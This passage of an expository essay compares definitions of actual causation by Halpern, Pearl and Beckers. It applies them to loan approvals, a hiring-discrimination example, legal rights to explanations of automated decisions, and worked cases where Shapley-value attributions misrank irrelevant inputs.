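Neither a lower income nor the absence of a fire would have changed the outcome on its own. But with a lower income, the applicant would have relied on her savings, while without a fire, the building would have depended less on its sprinklers.

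### Joint causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives a different answer for the granted applicant. Her income is not a cause by itself, for the reason already given. Neither are her savings, because with an income of 250,000 she gets the loan even if they are zero, and the deposit fails in the same way. So we have to try pairs:

- With an income of 50,000 and savings of 20,000, her total would have been 150,000 and the lender would have refused her.
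- With an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 10,000, her savings would have been 25,000 and her total 175,000, which also means a refusal.

Both pairs are minimal, so income with savings is one joint cause and income with deposit is another. Savings with deposit is not a cause, because her income would still have been sufficient.

A lender that reported the first pair might tell her "your income and savings together caused the approval". Most people would take that to mean she needed both, when either was enough. She might then turn down a job that would have used up her savings in moving costs but kept her income at 250,000. Beckers' definition makes this misunderstanding less likely because it lists income and savings as separate causes and gives a contrasting value for each. Unlike his two separate causes, though, the joint cause conveys that both would have had to be lower for her to lose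 the loan.

If parts of causes count as causes, as Halpern suggests, then income and savings are causes under both definitions, and the definitions disagree only about the deposit.

Feature attribution doesn't separate these possibilities either. Suppose we attribute the decision using the refused applicant, with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, as the baseline. Changing either figure to that of the applicant who was granted the loan is enough for approval, so income and savings each score 1/2, as the two matches did in both fires. If the baseline is instead the successful applicant from the last section, both score 0, because the decisions are the same and there is no difference to divide between the features.

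A counterfactual explanation of an outcome cites a set of facts and an alternative to each. By Theorem 4 in Beckers' paper, some part of that set, rather than the corresponding alternatives, is an actual cause of the outcome. Here, an income of 250,000 rather than 50,000 and savings of 125,000 rather than 20,000 are together a counterfactual explanation of the approval, and each is an actual cause on its own.

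The proof starts with the facts that guarantee the actual outcome and removes anything unnecessary. At least one of the facts that the counterfactual explanation changes must remain, because otherwise the unchanged facts would guarantee the actual outcome and the alternatives could not have produced a different one. For the same reason, the alternative values cannot replace the facts that remain. The converse of the theorem is false, because the applicant's income is an actual cause but no counterfactual explanation consists of income alone.

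### The 2021 definition and its rivals

Definition 15 is the same as the one Beckers had already reached by another route in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, except for a minor difference in how it requires causes to be minimal. That paper begins with an old idea from law and philosophy, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Pearl had said that his account of causation captured this idea, but Beckers argues that Pearl and Halpern abandoned it and then patched their definitions whenever someone found a counterexample.

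Beckers makes the idea precise in twelve ways, by combining six kinds of sufficiency with two kinds of necessity. Facts can be weakly, strongly or directly sufficient, either in every context or only in the actual one. A fact can be necessary in the sense that some other value would not have been sufficient, or in the sense that the remaining facts are not sufficient without it. One of the twelve combinations cannot be satisfied and several others are equivalent, which leaves six distinct definitions. One of these is the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which uses weak sufficiency in the actual context.

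He rejects four of the other five:

- Direct sufficiency allows only variables that appear in the outcome's own equation to be causes.
- Weak sufficiency in every context, with the first sense of necessity, makes Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, because the bottle always breaks if he throws.
- Weak sufficiency in every context, with the second sense, sometimes excludes facts that pass the but-for test.
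- Strong sufficiency with the second sense makes any fact that is strongly sufficient on its own a cause. An engineer who switches a train to another track would then cause it to arrive, even if both tracks lead to the same station.

That leaves strong sufficiency with the first sense of necessity. Among the examples that Halpern and Pearl discuss, this combination gives a different result from the modified definition only once, in a vote among five ranch hands. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for a round-up, the other three vote against it, and the round-up wins. Under the modified definition, even the votes against are parts of causes because, for instance, the majority would have decided against the round-up if the second and third had both voted the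 other way. Halpern agrees that only the first two votes should count, but he would get this result by adding variables to the model. He defends this general approach in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), where he argues that such examples fit two different stories and that extra variables show which one is meant.

The other disagreement matters more for the loan. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of *Actual Causality*, Halpern's 2016 book, describe a gang whose leader orders the members to join him in shooting someone. They always obey, and any one shot would kill. With one member, the equations are

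Member = Leader

Death = Leader ∨ Member

The leader passes the but-for test because nobody would have shot if he hadn't. The member fails it, and he can't be part of a joint cause with the leader because the leader is already a cause alone. So under the modified definition, the member's shot did not cause the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". Under Beckers' 2021 definition, both shots are causes because each is sufficient for the death.

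The granted applicant's case takes the same form if we remove her deposit. She then has savings of 75,000, all from her income. If she had earned nothing, she would have had no savings and no loan, so her income becomes a cause by itself under the modified definition. Her savings are no longer part of a cause, although they still exceed the amount that guarantees the loan at any income. A lender using this definition would stop mentioning her savings because they came from her income.

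Beckers finds a similar instability in the story of the prisoner, who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In all the versions he compares, A loads and C shoots, but the equations linking B and C vary. Under his definition, A's loading is a cause exactly when B shoots. The modified definition gives different answers even when B does the same thing. A's loading is part of a cause if C shoots because B does, but not if B shoots because C does. It is also part of a cause if C shoots only because B doesn't, even though nobody fires the gun A loaded. Beckers allows that someone might find a consistent rationale for this pattern, but without one it counts against the modified definition.

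### The 2025 definition

The 2021 paper still relied on examples to choose between definitions, while the 2022 paper justified its definition by how explanations guide action. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) changes both the definition and its justification. The new justification is that claims about actual causes help people learn a causal model and communicate it to others.

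If an outcome depends on a fact, there must be a causal route from the fact to the outcome, so a single claim of dependence reveals part of the model's structure. But someone who has learned a model from experiments can't be sure it is complete. They should also consider simpler versions with some of the causal links removed, giving less weight to versions with more links missing. Beckers proposes that a claim of actual causation is a claim that the outcome depends on the cause in at least one of these simpler versions.

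To state this, he uses nondeterministic causal models, in which an equation may allow several values. Picture the model as a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. One can remove an arrow from X to Y under two conditions:

- No other route from X to Y remains.
- The actual values of Y's remaining inputs still guarantee Y's actual value.

For other values of the remaining inputs, the new equation allows every result that the removed variable could have produced. Under Definition 19, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if, in the original model or some simplification of it, the outcome might have been different had X been different.

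In the rock-throwing example, we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle because Suzy's hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. In the new equation, BS is 1 if SH = 1 and can be either 0 or 1 otherwise. The bottle might therefore not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. No permitted simplification makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

We can apply the same steps to the granted applicant. Her income guarantees the loan, so the arrow from savings to the decision can go:

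Loan = 1 if Income > 225,000, and otherwise either 0 or 1

Her income is still a cause, with the same dividing line as before, because she might have been refused on an income of 200,000, but her savings are not a cause. To make the loan depend on her savings, we would have to remove the arrow from income to the decision. Because income also affects the decision through savings, we would have to remove the arrow from income to savings too. The second condition rules this out, since a deposit of 50,000 does not guarantee savings of 125,000. The deposit is not a cause for the same reason. Nothing changes in the sprinkler example, where the fire is still not a cause of the building's survival.

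The definitions therefore disagree about the granted applicant as follows:

| Definition | Income | Savings | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of two joint causes | Part of one | Part of one |
| Beckers, 2021 and 2022 | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Beckers, 2025 | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Under the two early Halpern-Pearl definitions, all three count as causes because the test can set other variables to values they did not have. For example, the loan depends on income if savings are set to zero.

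Beckers writes that the new verdicts are almost identical to the old ones and agree with them on every example in the 2021 paper. The obedient gang appears to be an exception. To make the death depend on the member's shot, we would have to remove the arrow from the leader to the death, but the leader also affects the death through the member. We also cannot remove the leader's influence on the member, because nothing else in the model guarantees that the member shoots. So under the definition as written, only the leader's shot is a cause. Beckers had earlier criticized the modified Halpern-Pearl definition for giving this same verdict.

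The 2025 definition does correct a different mistake in the old one. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Nobody would say that her failure to throw caused it to break, and under the old definition it is not a cause in the simplest model. But it becomes a cause if the model also includes whether Suzy's aim is accurate. If she doesn't throw, she certainly misses, but if she throws, whether she hits depends on her aim, so throwing no longer guarantees how the bottle breaks. Under the 2025 definition, her failure to throw is not a cause in either model.

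### Can an explanation rest on a changing definition?

A lender that adopted the 2022 definition would tell the approved applicant that her savings were a cause of the approval. If it switched to the 2025 definition, it would have to withdraw that claim, although nothing about her or the loan formula had changed. Beckers proposed yet another definition in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), and Halpern and Pearl's definition has had three versions. One could reasonably object that a concept this unsettled should not be used to explain decisions to the people they affect.

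Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010), in *Actual causation*, trace the problem to the standard methods. They doubt that these methods will lead to a correct account of actual causation, though they do not rule one out. Beckers agrees that examples alone cannot settle the matter, because there are too many of them and people's intuitions conflict.

In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) has since made a similar complaint about Andreas and Günther, who proposed seven definitions in seven papers. He objects that they cited the intuitive verdicts on several examples as evidence, then changed their minds about those examples. He also proves that two of the definitions, which they present as belonging to rival approaches, always give the same verdicts. Counting published definitions can therefore exaggerate the real disagreement. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition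 likewise turned out to be one of Beckers' own twelve.

Beckers answers the objection by basing his definition on what causal claims are for. This is an improvement, because it gives a reason other than people's intuitions about Suzy and Billy for preferring one definition. But it doesn't settle the choice alone, because guiding action and communicating a model lead to different verdicts on the applicant's savings. The 2022 verdict is more useful to her, since she would want to know that her savings would protect her if she lost her job. Beckers also still accepts that a definition of actual causation must give defensible verdicts on the examples in the literature, and his case against his old definition rests on an intuition about Suzy's failure to throw.

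The theory of counterfactuals behind the definition is also still changing. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that Pearl's account of counterfactuals does not apply to every causal model and proposes a replacement. A later revision of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) disputes how Beckers evaluates counterfactuals in nondeterministic models, and argues that its own version, unlike Beckers', preserves the predictive power of causal statements. This dispute matters for the 2025 definition even when the original equations are deterministic, as in the loan example, because removing an arrow can introduce uncertainty.

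Researchers who need a definition for practical work can choose one for other reasons. Woydt and colleagues, whose algorithm lists every actual cause of an outcome, describe the modified Halpern-Pearl definition as one of several proposals. They adopt it because it is conceptually clear and takes relatively little computation to check.

The disagreement matters less for the granted applicant than the table suggests. The lender's equations imply that an income above 225,000 guarantees the loan at any level of savings, that savings above 45,000 guarantee it at any income, and that she would have been refused only if both had been lower. A lender that states these facts, with their conditions, gives an explanation that remains correct if the definition of cause changes. The choice of definition is harder to avoid when a rule depends on whether something was a cause, as in Beckers' proposal to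 judge the fairness of a decision by whether a protected characteristic caused it.

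## A rejected job applicant: discrimination that a comparison of outcomes misses

Beckers illustrates that proposal with a hiring process in which either of two people can veto an applicant. Billy rejects religious applicants, and Cindy rejects applicants who are not religious. Let A be 1 for a religious applicant, B and C be 1 if Billy or Cindy objects, and Y be 1 if the applicant gets the job:

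B = A

C = ¬A

Y = ¬B ∧ ¬C

The equations would be the same if Billy and Cindy were two screening programs. Suppose a religious person applies, Billy objects, Cindy does not, and the employer rejects the applicant.

| Case | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not religious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not religious, C held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not religious, B held at 1 and C at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

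The second row is the but-for test. If the applicant had not had that religion, Cindy would have objected instead of Billy, so the outcome does not depend on religion. An auditor who compares hiring rates will find 0% in both groups and conclude that the average effect of religion is zero. Religion's attribution score is also 0 against any baseline, because the output never varies. The process even satisfies counterfactual fairness, a standard that Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. In its basic form, it requires that a decision have no but-for dependence on a protected characteristic, a trait such as religion or race on which the law forbids discrimination.

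In the third row, Cindy's non-objection is held fixed, and the applicant now gets the job. With that non-objection as the witness, religion is an actual cause of the rejection. The same reasoning applies to an applicant who is not religious, with Billy's non-objection as the witness. In the fourth row, everything else is held fixed, as in ordinary counterfactual explanations. Billy's objection then stays in place, so changing the applicant's religion does not change the outcome.

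The definitions that disagreed about the granted loan agree here that the applicant's religion caused the rejection. Under Beckers' 2022 definition, being religious guarantees rejection whatever Cindy does, provided nobody interferes with Billy's response. Not being religious gives no such guarantee, so that value cannot replace the actual one. Because Billy's objection settles the decision, his 2025 definition lets us remove the arrow from Cindy to the decision, and the applicant might then have got the job if they had not been religious.

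### Fairness along paths

Beckers turns this into a general test (Definition 18). Someone first decides which paths from the protected characteristic to the outcome are unfair, where a path is a chain of variables that each affect the next. The model is fair if there is no context in which the characteristic is an actual cause of the outcome along unfair paths alone. For example, a college hiring a theology teacher might treat the path from religion through a theology degree as fair and the path through an interviewer's prejudice as unfair.

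Other researchers had already restricted counterfactual fairness to unfair paths. Their path-specific version tests whether a different religion would change the outcome through those paths alone. Beckers counts both paths in the hiring example as unfair, so the test changes B and C together. This gives the second row of the table, and the process passes.

That result depends on testing the two paths together. If the change of religion acts only through Billy, Cindy still responds as she would to a religious applicant, and we get the third row. A path-specific test that tried every combination of unfair paths would therefore also detect Billy's discrimination. Definition 18 includes this search, since a cause needs only one unfair path, whereas in the usual version someone has to specify which paths to test.

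Under Definition 18, a model is unfair if religion causes an outcome along an unfair path in even one context, however rare. Beckers says the definition can easily be extended to probabilistic models, which an employer would need to distinguish a reviewer who is occasionally biased from one who always is.

### Nobody would have got the job

One can object that nobody in this example is worse off because of their religion. A non-religious applicant would also have missed out on the job. If discrimination means treating someone worse than one would treat a person of another religion, then Billy and Cindy's employer does not discriminate.

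But the hiring rates are equal only because two prejudices cancel out. If the employer replaces Cindy with someone who never objects, the rate rises to 100% for non-religious applicants and stays at 0% for religious ones. A comparison of outcomes would reveal discrimination only after Cindy is replaced, even though Billy behaves the same way throughout. To decide whom to retrain, the employer needs to know about both reviewers.

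The US Supreme Court answered a similar objection in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). It imagined an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat the sexes equally as groups, but the Court reasoned that firing both people doubles its liability, because the law protects individuals. The parallel is not exact, because each dismissal depends on sex in the but-for sense (a man with the woman's manner would have kept his job), while the rejection in Beckers' example does not depend on religion in that way.

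A harder problem is that the equations contain nothing about prejudice. Suppose an office sends religious applicants to one clerk and everyone else to another, and both clerks approve everybody. If each clerk's approval has its own variable, the equations have the same form as before, with approval in place of rejection, so religion is an actual cause of every approval. The example of the railway switch between two tracks to the same station also has this form if each track has its own variable. Yet Beckers uses it as a case where the switch should not count as a cause of the arrival.

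We could avoid the result by using a single variable for which clerk handled the application, since approval follows either way, but the same change would clear Billy and Cindy. In both stories the employer could replace one person and keep the other, which is a good reason to use separate variables. The cases differ because we have already judged Billy's path unfair. Definition 18 gives the consequences of that judgement, but we have to make the judgement on other grounds.

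### What the law requires an explanation to contain

Billy and Cindy's applicant would need to know the reason for the rejection before challenging it. European and American law give some people a right to an explanation of a single decision, though what the explanation must include varies.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The General Data Protection Regulation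 (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people this right when a significant decision about them is made solely by automated means.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended disclosing the formula and the value the agency gave the customer on each factor. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Austrian court could also find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency still claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

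The judgment therefore requires an account of how the system used a person's data. A counterfactual may be enough, and a list of causes is not required, but the words "actually applied" exclude plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. The Court also wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. If Billy and Cindy were programs, a counterfactual about religion would defeat that purpose. The applicant would correctly learn that a different religion would not have changed the result, but not that the programs had used religion, which is the best ground for a challenge. A statement of which data the programs used would reveal this. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions "based on" sensitive data such as religious beliefs, and a decision can be based on religion even if a different religion would not have changed it.

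Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a second right, to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the "main elements of the decision". It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The required explanation is closest to a list of factors and need not include a counterfactual. The requirement to explain the AI system's role would help if Billy were a program and Cindy a person, because the employer would have to explain that the objection came from the program.

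The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus left that date unchanged. But in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Another clause exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this exemption could leave an applicant rejected by an older recruitment system with no right to an explanation.

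US credit rules most plainly call for a list of factors. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

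A lender with a scoring system may choose which reasons to give for a refusal by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with an average. One approved method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and another uses the average among all applicants. Both are forms of feature attribution, with the average as the baseline. Suppose applicants who only just qualify average 55,000 in income and 35,000 in savings. The refused loan applicant has an income of 75,000, which is above average, and savings of 25,000, which are below. The lender would give savings as the reason and leave out income, although a higher income would also have got her the loan. A notice with reasons chosen this way can be accurate and still omit a but-for cause.

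Other parts of the commentary come closer to actual causation. If a lender refuses someone because of a factor that calls for automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that factor. If the lender combines a scoring system with a human reviewer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If that rule applied to hiring, the reason would have to come from Billy's objection, and it would be irrelevant that Cindy might have objected to a different applicant.

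These duties remained in force in late 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn two earlier circulars on how they apply to AI. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, withdrawn in May 2025, and Forvis Mazars (2025) lists a 2023 circular on lenders' use of sample forms among the withdrawn documents. Liput's mortgage trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the agency issued a new circular in May 2026, which again told lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. Neither the withdrawals nor the new circular changed Regulation B.

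In 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. The consumer-law organisation NCLC reports that the change took effect on 21 July and is being challenged in federal court. According to KPMG (2026), the agency holds that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action. An effects test would not have caught a lender that worked like Billy and Cindy, since their effects are equal. But without the test, claims under the federal credit statute depend more on showing that a protected characteristic was a reason for the decision.

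### Several sufficient reasons

In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and noted that an event can have many but-for causes. As with the two matches, the test fails when each of several reasons is sufficient. Suppose Cindy has no prejudice and rejects only unqualified applicants. Both reviewers now reject an applicant who is religious and unqualified, and changing only the applicant's religion would not change the outcome. Religion is still a cause under Beckers' 2022 definition, and under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition it is part of a joint cause with the lack of a qualification.

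In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed an employer to escape liability for discrimination by proving that it would have made the same decision without the forbidden reason. Congress changed this in 1991, and an employee can now establish a violation by showing that religion, race, colour, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway still avoids paying damages or having to hire the person.

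The change does not cover every kind of discrimination. Age claims come under a different statute, and in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the Court required but-for causation for them. An employer with a second sufficient reason can therefore violate federal law if the forbidden reason is religion, but not if it is age. British courts have used a test closer to the motivating-factor test. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords considered it enough that race had a significant influence on the outcome.

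The employer's defence under the 1991 law also requires a different comparison from counterfactual fairness. The defence depends on what the employer would have done without the forbidden motive, rather than what it would have done with an applicant of another religion. In Beckers' original example, if we remove Billy's prejudice and leave the applicant religious, Cindy doesn't object and the applicant gets the job, so the defence should fail.

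| | Billy and Cindy both prejudiced | Only Billy prejudiced, applicant unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Would another religion have changed the outcome? | No | No |
| Would removing Billy's prejudice have changed it? | Yes | No |
| Was religion an actual cause (Beckers, 2022)? | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary but-for test can thus detect the discrimination in Beckers' own example if it is applied to Billy's objection rather than the applicant's religion. This makes the example weaker evidence for a special definition of causation than it first appears. The unqualified applicant is better evidence, because neither but-for question reveals that religion was one of the reasons for the rejection. The motivating-factor standard and Beckers' definition both reveal this, without implying that the applicant would otherwise have got the job.

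## A two-input classifier: when causes reduce to logic and Shapley values go astray

In the hiring example, religion counted as a cause of the rejection only because the model had a separate variable for each reviewer's objection. Most methods for explaining AI decisions use a simpler model, with several inputs, one output and no variables in between. Many also make the independence assumption. Beckers thinks this assumption rarely holds, and he proves three theorems that show how many distinctions disappear under it.

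### What independence does to the definitions

Under the independence assumption:

- weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent (Theorem 1);
- if an outcome depends on a fact under one witness, it does so under every other witness, including an empty one (Theorem 3);
- direct causes, actual causes and parts of good sufficient explanations are the same facts (Theorem 5).

All three results hold because changing one input leaves the others as they were, so the choice of witness doesn't matter. A weak guarantee holds in every context, and every combination of the other inputs occurs in some context. The guarantee is therefore direct, because it holds whatever the other inputs are. For Theorem 5, if any part of a minimal guarantee is removed, the remaining parts no longer guarantee the outcome. Some other value of the removed part must then fail to guarantee the outcome with those remaining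 parts, so that value cannot replace the actual one.

For the applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, a model of the lender's formula alone has income and savings as separate inputs. Each guarantees the loan, so both are causes under Beckers' 2022 definition. His 2025 definition excluded her savings when the model linked them to her income. Without that link, we can remove the arrow from income to the decision, because her savings guarantee the loan by themselves. The decision then depends on her savings, so the two definitions agree.

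One of Beckers' distinctions, between causes and optimal causes, still applies. Suppose an outcome occurs if X is 2, or if X and A are both 1, and both are in fact 1. X = 1 is then a cause, but not an optimal one, because X = 2 would guarantee the outcome without A.

### The same inputs in both kinds of set

A minimal change set, also called a contrastive explanation, is a set of inputs that can be changed to alter the output while the rest stay fixed, and from which no input can be left out. When the inputs are independent, such a set is exactly a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, because the witness makes no difference and AC3 requires minimality.

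Minimal change sets and minimal sufficient sets determine each other. Using the lender's formula alone, the two loan applicants have these sets:

| | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Income and savings together | Income; savings |
| Granted applicant | Income; savings | Income and savings together |

In general, a set of inputs guarantees the output exactly when no change to the other inputs can alter the output. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one input from every minimal change set, and it is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. Likewise, the minimal change sets are the smallest sets, in the same sense, that contain at least one input from every minimal sufficient set. This relation goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

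An input therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set, which is Proposition 1 in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). Removing an input from a minimal sufficient set leaves a set that shares no input with some minimal change set, so the removed input must belong to that change set. Conversely, if an input is in a minimal change set, fixing every input outside that set does not guarantee the output, but fixing this input as well does. Some minimal sufficient set must therefore contain it.

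An input is called relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant inputs are exactly those that belong to some actual cause, by Theorem 5 under Beckers' definition and by the duality under Halpern's. The two definitions group the inputs differently, but a method that lists both kinds of set already gives both groupings. Beckers' definition adds only the contrasting value, such as an income of 200,000 rather than 250,000, which anyone who can run the software can find by trying values. So for independent inputs, the causal definition adds essentially nothing to a logic-based explanation. It differs much more from feature attribution.

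### Working through the two-input classifier

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a family of small classifiers. One member has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and sorts cases into classes numbered 0, 1 and 4:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The actual input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. If we change x₁ to 0, the output becomes 0, so x₁ = 1 is a cause. If we change x₂ to 0, the output is still 1. Changing both inputs gives 4, but that set is not minimal because changing x₁ alone is enough. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so x₁ also forms the only minimal sufficient set, which makes input 1 relevant and input 2 irrelevant.

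To find the Shapley values, we take v(S) to be the average output over all cases that share the actual values of the inputs in S, with all four cases equally likely:

| Inputs in S | Cases that remain | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (4 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5 |
| Input 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Input 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

The two inputs can be added in either order. If input 1 comes first, it moves the average from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5, and input 2 then adds nothing. If input 2 comes first, it moves the average from 1.5 to 0.5, a change of −1, and input 1 then moves it back up by 0.5. The scores are the averages over the two orders:

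Input 1: (−0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0

Input 2: (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5

Input 1, the only cause of the output, scores 0, and input 2, which could have made no difference, gets all of the credit. Létoffé and colleagues show that changing the outputs for the two cases where x₁ is 0 can make input 2's score arbitrarily large while input 1's stays at 0.

The score of exactly 0 depends on treating all cases as equally likely. If x₂ were 1 in nine cases out of ten, the average output would be 0.7, and the scores would be 0.4 for input 1 and −0.1 for input 2. That ranking is correct, although the irrelevant input still gets a nonzero score. Averaging class numbers is also odd. Swapping the labels 0 and 4 doesn't change how the classifier sorts cases, but when all cases are equally likely, it changes the scores to −1 and 0.5.

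### How common are such failures?

The same thing happens when the output is yes or no, so the labels are not the whole problem. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four inputs that works like an alarm. The alarm sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors fires. Suppose it is on, no sensor fires, and it stays silent. If any one sensor had fired, the alarm would have sounded, but switching it off would have changed nothing. The three sensor readings form the only minimal sufficient set, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.17 and each sensor has −0.12, so the switch ranks first by absolute size.

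Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every function from four yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, apart from the two that always give the same answer. For 99.7% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant input had a score other than 0 in at least one case. For 61.7%, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. These percentages make the failures look more common than they are, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 cases fails. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million cases, and it had the highest score, as in the alarm example, in only 0.16%.

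Most of those functions are unlike anything a developer would train. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports on more realistic ones, decision trees trained on six public benchmark datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no inputs. Exact Shapley values can be computed for these trees. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 995 of 3,200 cases, or 31%, and the rate ranged from 3% to 59% across the datasets. In one case, two irrelevant inputs ranked above six of the seven relevant ones.

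Huang and Marques-Silva originally set out to test how well the SHAP tool approximates exact Shapley values. SHAP ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact values in only 3.5% of the cases. A user of the tool may therefore face two errors, one in the approximation and one in the exact values themselves.

In *A Refutation*, Huang and Marques-Silva proved that these failures can occur with any number of inputs above a small minimum. To show that an irrelevant input can get the top score, the proof adds more sensors to the same alarm. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation*, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of the paper by Marques-Silva and Huang.

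Létoffé and colleagues addressed the possible objection that the examples were artificial by constructing AI models with numerical inputs and outputs that fail in the same way. In each model, the one relevant input scores 0 and the irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. Some of these models are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Developers often want this property because it makes a model less sensitive to small disturbances.

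These proofs show that smoothness alone does not prevent the problem, but not how often it arises in AI models that people use. The best evidence on frequency is still the six small decision trees, where the researchers again treated all inputs as equally likely. They inferred that the rankings would mislead people but did not test this with anyone.

### Do the scores answer a different question?

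A defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores correctly measure something else, which is how learning each input's value changes the expected output. In the two-input example, the average output is 1.5 and the actual output is 1, and the scores divide the difference of −0.5 between the inputs. Learning that x₂ is 1 rules out the output of 4, so it lowers the expected output. In the alarm example, learning that the alarm is on doubles the chance that it sounds, from 3/16 to 3/8, while learning that a sensor is quiet makes the sound less likely overall. On this reading, the positive score for the switch and the negative scores for the sensors are reasonable.

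Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs because an irrelevant input is not needed either to keep the output or to change it. They add that the signs often fail to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. For 11.7% of the four-input functions, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one with the same sign in at least one case.

They also quote a promise that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko made about such scores in 2010, that a feature with no influence on the prediction scores 0. Whether this holds depends on what "the prediction" means. Shapley's axioms require a score of 0 only for an input that makes no difference in any case, and input 2 affects the classifier's output when x₁ is 0, so the scores satisfy the axioms. But someone who asks why this case received this output would naturally take the promise to be about this output, on which input 2 had no influence.

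So the defence answers the objection that the mathematics is flawed. But it involves conceding the point that matters for explaining a decision: an input's score, whether 0 or large, does not show whether the decision depended on that input.

### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function v, not Shapley's formula. The formula divides up whatever quantity v measures, and the average output is the wrong quantity for this purpose. They propose several replacements for v and a small change to the SHAP tool that removes some of the failures with almost no extra computation.

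One replacement ignores the size of the output and records only whether it is the same as the actual one. v(S) is then the proportion of the remaining cases with the same output. In the two-input example, this is 1/2 with no inputs, 1 with input 1, 1/2 with input 2, and 1 with both:

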